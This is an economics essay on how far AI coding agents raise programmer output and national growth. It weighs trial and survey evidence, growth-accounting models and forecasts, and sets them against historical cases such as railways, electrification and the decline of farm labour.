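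This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools are several generations old. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% among the 47 newcomers, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR reported the new data in February 2026 but called them unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the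 estimate. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part.

After its experiment ran into problems, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students (METR (2026)). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answer for the gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. With one wording, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

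There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. The respondents' figure for March 2025 also covers a time when METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down, though the two groups did different work. The gap between speed and value is more believable than either number alone, since such a gap arises when people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

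*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the company gave Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. After six months they had started 14% more data-based projects than a control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a research paper. The groups also differed only modestly in their AI use, with 42% using AI for analysis against 35% in the control group, so the trial measures the effect of somewhat more AI use rather than of AI against none.

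### Is the gap closing?

The estimates by Demirer and colleagues make it possible to compare autocomplete with the interactive agents that came three years later.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in commits | 36% | 109% |
| Rise in pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Rise in releases | 10% | 20% |
| Pull-request gain as a share of commit gain | 31% | 60% |
| Release gain as a share of commit gain | 28% | 19% |

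With interactive agents, more of the gain in commits carries through to pull requests than with autocomplete. Autonomous agents raise pull requests further, by 72%, because they write them without help. But a smaller share of the commit gain reaches releases with the newer tools, 19% compared with 28% for autocomplete. This drop may be noise, since the release estimates are imprecise and the two groups of developers differ, but there is no sign that the share is rising. Newer tools have doubled the gain in releases by producing much larger gains at earlier stages, and the main loss now occurs between the pull request and the release.

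It is unclear whether better models alone will help developers get more done. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the increase to the model. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users at their company gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. But only 36 developers there still worked without AI by the last release, so the test was weak. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title.

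People still decide what to build, judge whether a change is good enough, choose when to publish and find the users. Of these tasks, judging changes is moving to machines fastest. Towards the end of the study period, the company that He and colleagues studied began approving some pull requests automatically. Reviewers' reading time no longer limits how many of these changes can go through, but nobody at the firm has looked at the code. The flat revert rate is reassuring about the first weeks after a change, but much less so about problems that take years to appear.

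The data in the GitHub and company studies of output stop in the spring of 2026. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the GitHub researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. In their model, with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, a tool that raised pull requests by half would raise releases by 18%, about twice the gain from an unlimited supply of free code.

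## How much can cheaper software add to national output?

If agents help programmers finish more software, the gain to the whole country depends on how large a part of its economy software is. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that covers this. To a first approximation, when one activity becomes more productive, national productivity rises by that gain multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. In symbols,

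Δ ln TFP ≈ s₁·Δ ln a₁ + s₂·Δ ln a₂ + …

where a₁ is productivity in the first activity, s₁ is that activity's share, and the sum runs over every activity. Δ ln is the change in the natural logarithm, which is almost the same as the percentage change when the change is small. If software is 2% of the economy and becomes 10% more productive, national productivity rises by about 0.2%.

A 10% gain lets programmers write the same software with roughly 10% fewer people and machines, which frees about 0.2% of the country's resources for other work. People may also rearrange other work to suit cheaper software, but in an efficient economy an extra worker or machine already adds about as much value in one use as in another, so a small rearrangement adds next to nothing. Applying the theorem therefore takes very little information about how an economy works. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in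 *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, note that it holds in any efficient economy in which doubling all the inputs doubles output.

Hulten's formula is less accurate for large changes because it keeps software's share fixed at 2%. For a tenfold gain, Δ ln a is 2.3, so the formula gives a 4.6% rise in output, and for an unlimited gain it gives unlimited output. If σ is below 1, people buy more software when it gets cheaper but spend a smaller share of their income on it, so each further improvement adds less to output. In 2019 the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out how to correct for this. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result, including that supplier networks and badly allocated resources can also move the true effect away from Hulten's estimate.

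### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti work out the extreme case. They divide the economy's tasks into software and everything else, then let the output of software become infinite while everything else stays as it was. With a general multiple g in place of infinity, their formula is

Y′/Y = [(1 − s) + s·g^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y′/Y is new output relative to old and s is software's share of GDP, which they put at about 2%. At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to 1/((1 − s) + s/g). That is Amdahl's law, with software's share of GDP in place of coding's share of the project. Unlimited software raises GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Ten times as much software raises it by 1/0.982, or about 1.8%, so a tenfold gain already takes nine tenths of what an infinite one would bring.

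The first two columns of results below use this formula, which doesn't count the benefit that the people and machines that used to make software can now do other work. The last two columns include that benefit by using the uplift formula for a developer's week, with software's 2% in place of coding's share of the week.

| σ | Tenfold gain, other work unchanged | Unlimited gain, other work unchanged | Tenfold gain, people move to other work | Unlimited gain, people move to other work |
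|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 3.3% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 8.4% |

So the 2% figure is somewhat too low even under its own assumptions, though even double that would be small. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, the average from a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour. They argue that σ between tasks can't be higher than that. Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

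A tenfold increase in finished software is also a generous assumption. The developer in the earlier example, who spent half the week coding, became only 2.3 times as productive at σ = 0.5 when coding sped up tenfold. If every software maker gained that much, GDP would rise by about 1.1%, with other work unchanged. If software output instead rose to 1.3 times its current level, the increase Demirer and colleagues measured for releases on GitHub, GDP would rise by about 0.5%.

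Jones and Tonetti then apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, so cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. If productivity in cognitive work became unlimited, GDP would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3 (nearer 19% without rounding) and by 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75 it would more than triple. The result depends heavily on σ, which hardly matters for software alone.

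Moving people to other work also matters much more here. If every displaced office worker became just as useful in the remaining jobs, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 125% instead of 50%. That is hard to believe over a few years, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Even the 50% gain would be a one-time rise in the level of output. Spread over 20 years, it would add about two percentage points a year to American growth, roughly doubling it, after which growth would return to its previous rate.

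### Does a 2% share miss most of what software does?

The 2% is a narrow count. Jones and Tonetti base it on the publishing industries, which include software publishers and made up less than 1.7% of GDP in 2021. That leaves out cloud computing and firms that design computer systems for clients. Bontadini and colleagues include these and arrive at 6.3% of the US nonfarm business economy, but still leave out most of the software that banks, carmakers and other firms write for themselves, which is about a fifth of all software investment. With a share of 6.3% and σ = 0.5, unlimited software would add 6.7% to output and a tenfold gain would add 6.0%.

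A wider objection is that software's share of spending understates its reach, because other industries use it to invent products and reorganise their work. A retailer might use a new program to redesign its deliveries, and a drug company might use one to choose which molecules to test. Bontadini and colleagues call AI an "innovation in the method of innovation" for this reason. Jones and Tonetti's framework has little room for such effects, because it contains a fixed list of long-standing tasks. In this framework, a new program can improve how an old task is done, as the tractor did for tilling soil, but it can't add a task to the list.

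To measure how much software has contributed so far, Bontadini and colleagues use growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources. Software contributes to output per hour in two ways:

- **Production effect.** Software industries become more productive themselves. In 2017–2024 their TFP grew 5.6% a year, which, weighted by their share, added 0.37 percentage points a year to national growth.
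- **Use effect.** Businesses everywhere work with more software. Software capital per hour grew nearly 10% a year and earned 6.9% of business income, which added 0.67 points a year.

Together these add up to about one percentage point a year, half of the 2% annual growth in US labour productivity over the period. "Software" here includes research and development (R&D) on software, such as the cost of training AI models.

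Software's apparent contribution of one percentage point a year raises output per hour by about 7% over seven years, which seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti. Software capital earned 4.9% of business income in 2012–2017, just before those seven years. With that share and σ = 0.5, their formula gives a maximum gain of only 5.2%, even from unlimited software.

The contradiction goes away if software kept taking on new tasks, which the formula rules out. If the list of tasks had been fixed and σ below 1, more plentiful software would have earned a shrinking share of income. Computers' share did fall, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as computing power became vastly cheaper. But software's share rose from 0.8% in 1974–1990 to 2.5% in the late 1990s and 6.9% in 2017–2024. Either software spread to more tasks or it replaces other inputs more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume. The first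 explanation fits their account of American history, in which most growth came from machines taking over more tasks.

Their 2% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the country would gain if today's software cost nothing to make. It is a poor guide to what happens if cheap code lets software spread into work that nobody has yet found worth programming. How far coding agents speed up that spread depends on whether the cost of writing code was holding it back. Use of new apps on Apple's and Google's stores has been flat, which suggests that, for consumer software at least, something else was holding it back.

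The "half of growth" figure doesn't show what coding agents can do either. Software also supplied half of labour productivity growth in 2012–2017, 0.4 points out of 0.8, before the technology behind today's chatbots existed. The later period ends in 2024, before agents were in wide use. Nearly two thirds of software's contribution is the use effect, which comes from firms buying or writing more software with money they could have spent on something else. Part of the jump in the software industries' measured TFP growth, from 2.5% to 5.6% a year, may also come from a change in measurement, because US statisticians introduced a quality-adjusted price index for cloud services that starts in 2016, just before the later period begins.

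Bontadini and colleagues also look ahead. In their model, when the industries that create knowledge improve faster than the rest of the economy, the extra growth in labour productivity is

extra growth = lead × (share + share / labour's share of income)

The first term is the gain from making knowledge more cheaply, and the second is the gain from firms using more of it as a result. The estimate for the United States uses a lead of 2.5 points a year, a share of 15% and a labour share of 60%, which gives 2.5 × (0.15 + 0.25) = 1 point a year. The estimate for Europe is 0.3 points a year.

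The 15% covers R&D, design, marketing and other business knowledge as well as software. The lead of 2.5 points comes mainly from software, whose advantage over the rest of the economy rose from 2.1 to 4.7 points a year between the two periods. Bontadini and colleagues attribute that rise to generative AI, although the later period starts five years before ChatGPT. They also assume marketing and design will gain in the same way. The extra growth lasts only as long as the lead does, so a one-off tenfold gain for programmers would not sustain it.

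### Why forecasts for the next decade disagree

Most ten-year forecasts of AI's effect start by applying Hulten's theorem to all the tasks AI can do. Forecasters multiply four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could help with, the fraction of those tasks for which firms will use it, the labour cost saved on each, and labour's share of total cost.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in 2024. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists its inputs. AI could help with 20% of tasks, firms would find it profitable to use on 23% of those, and it would cut their labour cost by 27%. Labour makes up 57% of total cost, so multiplying the four figures gives a 0.71% rise in TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu expected even less, under 0.53%, because early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

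Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios in September 2026, which they describe as illustrations rather than predictions. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's first and last inputs but uses a much larger saving per task. The table gives the inputs for each, with the gains per task converted to the implied cut in cost or time.

| Forecast | Tasks AI could help with | Fraction on which firms use it | Cut in labour cost or time | Total rise in TFP | Period |
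|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | to 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3% | to 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 14% | to 2030 |
| *Scaling Laws* | 19.9% | all | 64% | 20% | ten years |

No single input explains the gap between Acemoglu and the substantial scenario. The share of tasks is 1.5 times as large, the fraction in use 1.7 times and the saving, measured in logarithms as the scenarios define it, also about 1.7 times. Each change looks modest, but multiplied together they make the result more than four times as large, and it arrives in about half the time. (The 14% for the extreme scenario is a first approximation, which Korinek and colleagues warn is unreliable for changes this big. They solve their model exactly when they simulate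 it.)

The 20% estimate from *Scaling Laws* is too high. Its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%, which the paper projects forward to an average productivity gain of 175%. It multiplies that percentage directly by the other inputs, but a 175% productivity gain cuts the time the work takes by only 64%. Using the logarithm, as Hulten's theorem requires, lowers the total from 20% to about 12%. The paper also applies the gain to every task within AI's reach, without allowing for firms that don't adopt it.

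The evidence on the saving per task is older than the forecasts make it seem. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) assumes a 30% gain. Its *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* bases this on seven studies of AI tools from 2020 to 2023, which report an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the three coding studies. Some of these studies measured extra output and others measured time saved, but saving 40% of the time on a task raises output per hour by 67%. When all the results are converted to output per hour, the average gain is 57%. None of the studies tested a coding agent, so a forecast based on today's tools would probably start from a larger saving on programming. But Hulten's theorem weights programming only by its share of costs, so even a very large saving there would raise national output by a few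 percent at most.

The estimate of the fraction of tasks on which firms will use AI is just as shaky. Acemoglu took his figure of 23% from another 2024 study. According to Cunningham, the International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast for the United States use the same number. Because these three low forecasts share one estimate of adoption, they are weaker evidence for a small effect than three independent forecasts would be.

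Other economists get higher figures from similar methods. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. When they instead compared AI with earlier technologies, they got 0.8 points if it resembles the digital boom of the 1990s and 1.3 if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's earlier paper for the OECD, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points. Their 2026 paper, which models 65 US industries, raises the upper figure to 0.9. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's, which applies the same accounting framework to records of how people use its Claude models and gets 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

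Some of the apparent disagreement arises because forecasters measure different things. The OECD range of 0.25 to 0.6 is for TFP, and the same scenarios give 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity, because more productive firms also invest more. GDP can rise even more. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, TFP is 3% higher in 2030 but GDP is 8.3% higher, because firms that hand tasks to AI buy a lot of computing equipment to perform them. In the modest and extreme scenarios, GDP is 1.6% and 32% higher, respectively. A GDP forecast can therefore be more than double a TFP forecast based on the same assumptions about AI.

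Few of these forecasts extend beyond ten years. An exception is the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. In the figures Cunningham quotes from it, AI's boost to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Projected GDP is 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would have been without AI, nearly 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075. Between 2055 and 2075, AI adds less than 0.05 points a year to growth.

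## Why did larger cost falls in the past leave growth near 2%?

A forecast that AI will add a fraction of a point to growth fits the historical record well. US income per person has grown about 2% a year for some 150 years, multiplying about twentyfold. The Great Depression pulled income far below that trend and the Second World War brought it back, but the trend itself has hardly changed. In his latest article, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones lists technologies that have arrived since the 1870s, including electrification, the combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. None of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

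### A hundred million times the computing power

Computing is the closest match to coding agents, and its costs fell much further than tenfold. Jones notes that people using a desktop computer now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Over 50 years, that increase works out at more than 40% a year, while growth of 2% a year made the average American about 2.7 times as rich.

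Part of the explanation is that if σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, as with software. If the price of computing falls a hundredfold relative to everything else and σ = 0.5, people use only ten times as much of it relative to other things, so their spending on it falls to about a tenth of what it was.

Something like this happened after 2000, when computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% to 3.0%. But Jones and Tonetti find that the share had been rising in the late 1990s, from about 3.7%, and the later fall is surprisingly small. If computers had kept doing the same jobs as in 2000 and σ were 0.5, halving their relative price would have been enough to cause that fall, and the price of computing power has fallen by far more than half. So computers, like software, either spread to new tasks or have a σ closer to 1.

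### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens to the rest of the economy when productivity grows much faster in one part of it. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players as long to perform today as it did in his lifetime. The players' wages still have to rise, because otherwise they would leave for industries where productivity and pay have gone up. So concerts keep getting more expensive compared with factory goods. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, also applies to teaching, nursing and haircuts.

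Growth also slows if the parts of an economy are complements, because spending shifts towards the parts that improve slowly, giving them more weight in Hulten's formula. The table below shows an imaginary economy in which productivity grows 10% a year in a fast sector and 1% a year in everything else. The fast sector starts with 30% of spending, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.5, and workers can move freely between them.

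| Year | Productivity in the fast sector | Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 25 | 11 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 117 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 13,800 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The fast sector keeps improving at the same pace, but its share of the economy shrinks until its progress adds little to overall growth. Much the same has happened in farming. One combine harvester now replaces dozens of workers, but farming has fallen from about half of the US economy to one or two per cent, so doubling farm productivity again would add very little to national output. In slides on the subject, Jones (2025) sums up Baumol's argument as growth being limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

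As a description of America, though, the table has a problem. Its growth rate fades from 3.7% towards 1%, and American growth didn't fade.

### What the railways saved

The economic historian Robert Fogel tested historians' former view that the railway made American growth possible. He asked how much more the country would have paid to move the same goods without it, and called this amount the social saving. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962), he calculated it for the wheat, corn, beef and pork that the Midwest sent to the East and South in 1890. Without railways, most of these goods would have gone by river, lake and canal.

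| Extra cost of using water instead of rail, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo losses | 6 |
| Moving cargo between vessels | 16 |
| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and routes closed for five months | 48 |
| Wagons to towns without a waterway | 20 |
| Canals and river works that taxpayers had funded | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

Freight charges alone were lower by water, so the railway's advantage came entirely from the other items. The total was 0.6% of a $12 billion economy. To allow for errors, Fogel raised this to about 1%, which he reckoned was equivalent to a three-month delay in the country's development.

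This was only one kind of traffic. According to *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), Fogel's 1964 book put the saving on all freight at no more than 4.7% of national output. More generally, Fogel argued that wide use doesn't prove large value. If railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals, they would still have taken nearly all the traffic while adding almost nothing to the economy. The biggest savings came where the alternative was a horse and wagon. Likewise, the rapid spread of coding agents shows that they are better than the alternative but not by how much.

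A social saving is in effect Hulten's calculation for a single industry, so it misses anything that cheap transport allowed other industries to do differently. The economic historian Paul David objected in 1969 that railways let factories grow large and cut their costs. He thought the true benefit might be ten times Fogel's figure, but named no industries as examples. Leunig suggests the retailer Sears, whose 786-page catalogue of 1897 depended on quick, reliable delivery.

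Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate part of the missing benefit. Using census records for manufacturing, they found that factories in many counties were producing too little, for reasons such as high markups or trouble borrowing. An extra dollar spent on materials and workers there brought in more than a dollar of revenue. Railways encouraged those factories to expand, which added 5.5% to national productivity by 1890. Adding the 2.7% they take from Fogel for cheaper transport brings the total to about three times that older estimate.

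They also estimate a much larger loss without railways, 27%, by assuming that fewer immigrants would have come. That calculation holds each worker's standard of living fixed, so the loss mostly reflects a smaller population. The 8% total is a better guide to income per person, and if it arrived over 50 years of railway building, it added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. For software, this suggests that Hulten's formula can underestimate gains by a factor of three when the economy is inefficient, but that even tripling a small gain may not visibly change the growth trend.

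### Forty years of electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David asked why computers had done so little for productivity. He answered that electricity had been just as slow to raise it. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still drove only about 5% of the machinery in American factories. Their share didn't reach half until around 1920.

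A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, they often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but little else. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then put machines in the order the work required, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter, single-storey factories. But few owners would tear down a working building, so most waited until the old one wore out.

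TFP growth in US manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account for roughly half of the increase. Yet the 1920s are only a small bump in the 150-year growth trend, because manufacturing was one part of the economy and the surge ended.

A firm that gives its programmers agents but keeps its old review process is like a factory with a new motor and the old shafts. But software teams can reorganise without putting up a new building, so the delay could be much shorter this time.

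### The boom of 1995–2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Its effect began to appear there in 1995. Output per hour in American business had grown about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, but it grew almost 3% a year from then until 2004. Chips were improving unusually fast, companies bought huge numbers of the cheaper computers, and retailers and wholesalers reorganised their stock and deliveries around them.

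Then growth fell back to about 1.5%. The economist John Fernald found in 2014 that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was sharpest in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it. This is consistent with firms having largely finished a one-off reorganisation. Nine years of faster growth had left output per hour about an eighth higher than it would otherwise have been, and that gain remained after growth slowed.

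The computer and internet boom raised growth by a little over one percentage point a year for nearly a decade, which is a good benchmark for coding agents. A boost that large and long would be a major economic event, but it would still raise the level of output without permanently raising the growth rate.

### Did 2% need all of these inventions?

The record so far could mean that new technology doesn't affect the growth rate, or that growth would have slowed without a steady supply of it. Jones calls this second possibility the Red Queen theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. In a May 2026 talk, Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next one. The imaginary economy in the Baumol table slows in this way because its fast sector gets better at the same tasks and never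 takes on a new one.

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much slower growth would have been without automation. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and machines improve faster. They estimate the gap at 3.6 percentage points a year or more for US private business since 1950. Only the tasks that machines already do benefit from it, and those make up about 35% of costs, so automation adds 0.35 × 3.6, or nearly 1.3 points a year. Everything else subtracts about 0.1, which brings the total close to actual TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

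Jones and Tonetti then consider what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their actual pace after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, and TFP would have risen about 12% over those 73 years instead of about 140%.

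In the model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. On this view, a tenfold saving on today's coding tasks matters less for long-run growth than whether firms keep finding new tasks for agents that are still getting better.

The 87% is much less certain than it sounds. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate what share of tasks machines took over in each decade, and they mark the paper as preliminary. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1 points a year, and the method no longer shows that freezing automation would have reduced growth much. Changing σ to 0.1 lowers the figure to 57%. Changing it to 0.5 raises the figure to 134%, which implies that productivity would have fallen for 70 years without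 new automation, and that is hard to believe. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have worked on the same things even if new automation had been impossible. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

Still, the direction of the result doesn't depend on ChatGPT. If σ is below 1, improving a fixed set of tasks gives less and less growth, so something must have kept adding to the set.

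### Karpathy and Patel

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving team, debated this record with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy argued that new technology spreads too gradually to change the growth rate. He said he had looked for the effects of AI, computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and found none. Even the iPhone, he said, launched without an app store and improved over years. Such gradual changes get "averaged up into the same exponential", and he expects AI to follow the same pattern and leave growth near 2%.

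Patel replied that growth has been steady only for the last two or three centuries, and that the industrial revolution raised it from about 0.2% a year to 2%. He expects another such jump, perhaps to 20%, because an AI that could replace a person would itself be labour. It would be like adding billions of workers who start companies and invent things. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over work that people used to do, and that Patel was assuming a sudden leap with no precedent. Karpathy was also suspicious of growth figures from before the industrial revolution.

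Both men get the history slightly wrong. Computers do show up in the statistics, in the boom of 1995 to 2004, although they didn't change the trend. The industrial revolution did bring a lasting rise in growth, even though the early data are poor. US income per person was roughly $4,000 in today's money in 1870. If it had always grown 2% a year, it would have been about $10 a year in 1570, which is too little to live on. Growth must once have been far slower, so the 2% rate can change.

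That doesn't make another jump likely. The industrial revolution is one case, spread over a century or more, and economists still disagree about its causes. Patel also mentioned Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew 10% a year or more for decades. They show that an economy can absorb change that fast, but they were catching up by using machines and methods that richer places had already developed, which a country at the frontier can't do.

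Karpathy and Patel may not disagree much about coding agents. Patel said he was talking about a full replacement for a human worker, not "LLM coding bots". Every invention on Jones's list sped up some kinds of work and left the rest to people, and for technologies like that the historical record strongly supports Karpathy's view. The record is much weaker evidence about a machine that could do nearly every job, including research and physical work, because no such machine has ever existed.

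## What can change while growth stays on trend?

In 1900 farms employed 41% of American workers, and by 2000 they employed 1.9%. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that over this period about 5 million tractors replaced nearly 22 million horses and mules, the number of farms fell by 63%, and the average farm went from producing about five commodities to about one. Farming's share of GDP fell from 17.4% in 1910 to 0.8% in 2018, according to *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2021). Over the same century, national income per person kept growing about 2% a year.

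Better farming helped the rest of the economy mainly by freeing people to work in it. The last column of the table shows how fast the nonfarm share of workers grew, which is a rough guide to how much the move off the land added to annual growth.

| Year | Workers in farming | Workers outside farming | Yearly growth in the outside share since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | 59% | |
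| 1930 | 21.5% | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| 1945 | 16% | 84% | 0.5% |
| 1970 | 4% | 96% | 0.5% |
| 2000 | 1.9% | 98.1% | 0.1% |

The move added up to a percentage point a year at first and almost nothing by the end, yet growth stayed near 2%, so other sources must have taken over. Across the whole century it multiplied the outside share by 1.66, while income per person rose about sevenfold. (The estimate treats a former farmhand as being as productive as anybody else, and ignores the fact that nearly a third of farmers already had some work off the farm in 1930.)

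Software can't free nearly as many people for other work as farming did. If it is 2% of the economy, moving every software maker into other work would give the rest of the economy a one-time increase of about 2%. The change could still be as large for software makers as it was for farmers.

### More programmers or fewer?

Farm jobs disappeared because people didn't eat ten times as much when food got cheaper. The number of programmers likewise depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written ε (epsilon). If ε is 1, a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1%.

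Suppose the human hours in a piece of software fall tenfold and its price falls tenfold with them. Buyers then want 10^ε times as much software, and each piece takes a tenth of the hours, so total hours change by a factor of

10^ε / 10 = 10^(ε−1)

| ε | Software made | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as many |

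For something that is a small part of total spending, ε is nearly equal to σ between it and everything else. Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3 therefore implies that programmers' hours would fall to about a fifth of their current level. An economist who expects cheap software to do little for GDP because σ is low should also expect most programmers to lose their current jobs.

The table assumes that the price falls as far as the hours do. If a project that cost 100 now costs 60, with 10 going to staff and the rest to agent fees and other costs, the price has fallen only by a factor of 1.7. At ε = 1.5, buyers want about twice as much software, and total hours drop to about a fifth. Keeping everybody employed would take an ε of about 4.5. A developer whose whole job speeds up 2.3 times, as in the earlier example of someone who codes for half the week, is in less danger than one whose job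 speeds up tenfold. Hours would fall by a third at ε = 0.5 and rise by half at ε = 1.5.

Automation has both raised and reduced employment in the past. Rinehart (2024) notes in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* that banks opened more branches after cash machines made them cheaper to run, and that computerised machine tools replaced semi-skilled factory workers while total employment rose. The economist James Bessen has described both effects in weaving. During the nineteenth century, machines cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98%, but the number of American weavers grew, because cloth had been expensive and people wanted much more of it. Once they had enough, further improvements cut jobs.

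Nobody has a reliable estimate of ε for software. Software's rising share of American business income suggests that cheaper software does not reduce total spending on it. But the past 50 years also brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones, each of which would have raised demand for software at any price. The flat use of new phone apps since agents arrived suggests a low ε, but this is weak evidence because most apps were already free, so their price to users could hardly fall. ε probably differs by type of software. A company needs only one payroll system however cheap they become, while a small firm that could never afford its own software might want dozens of programs.

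### Programmers' jobs so far

Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up or grew. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide shocks.

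*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) found a similar pattern in data on 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) studied 11 occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, including software development. It found no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared, and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

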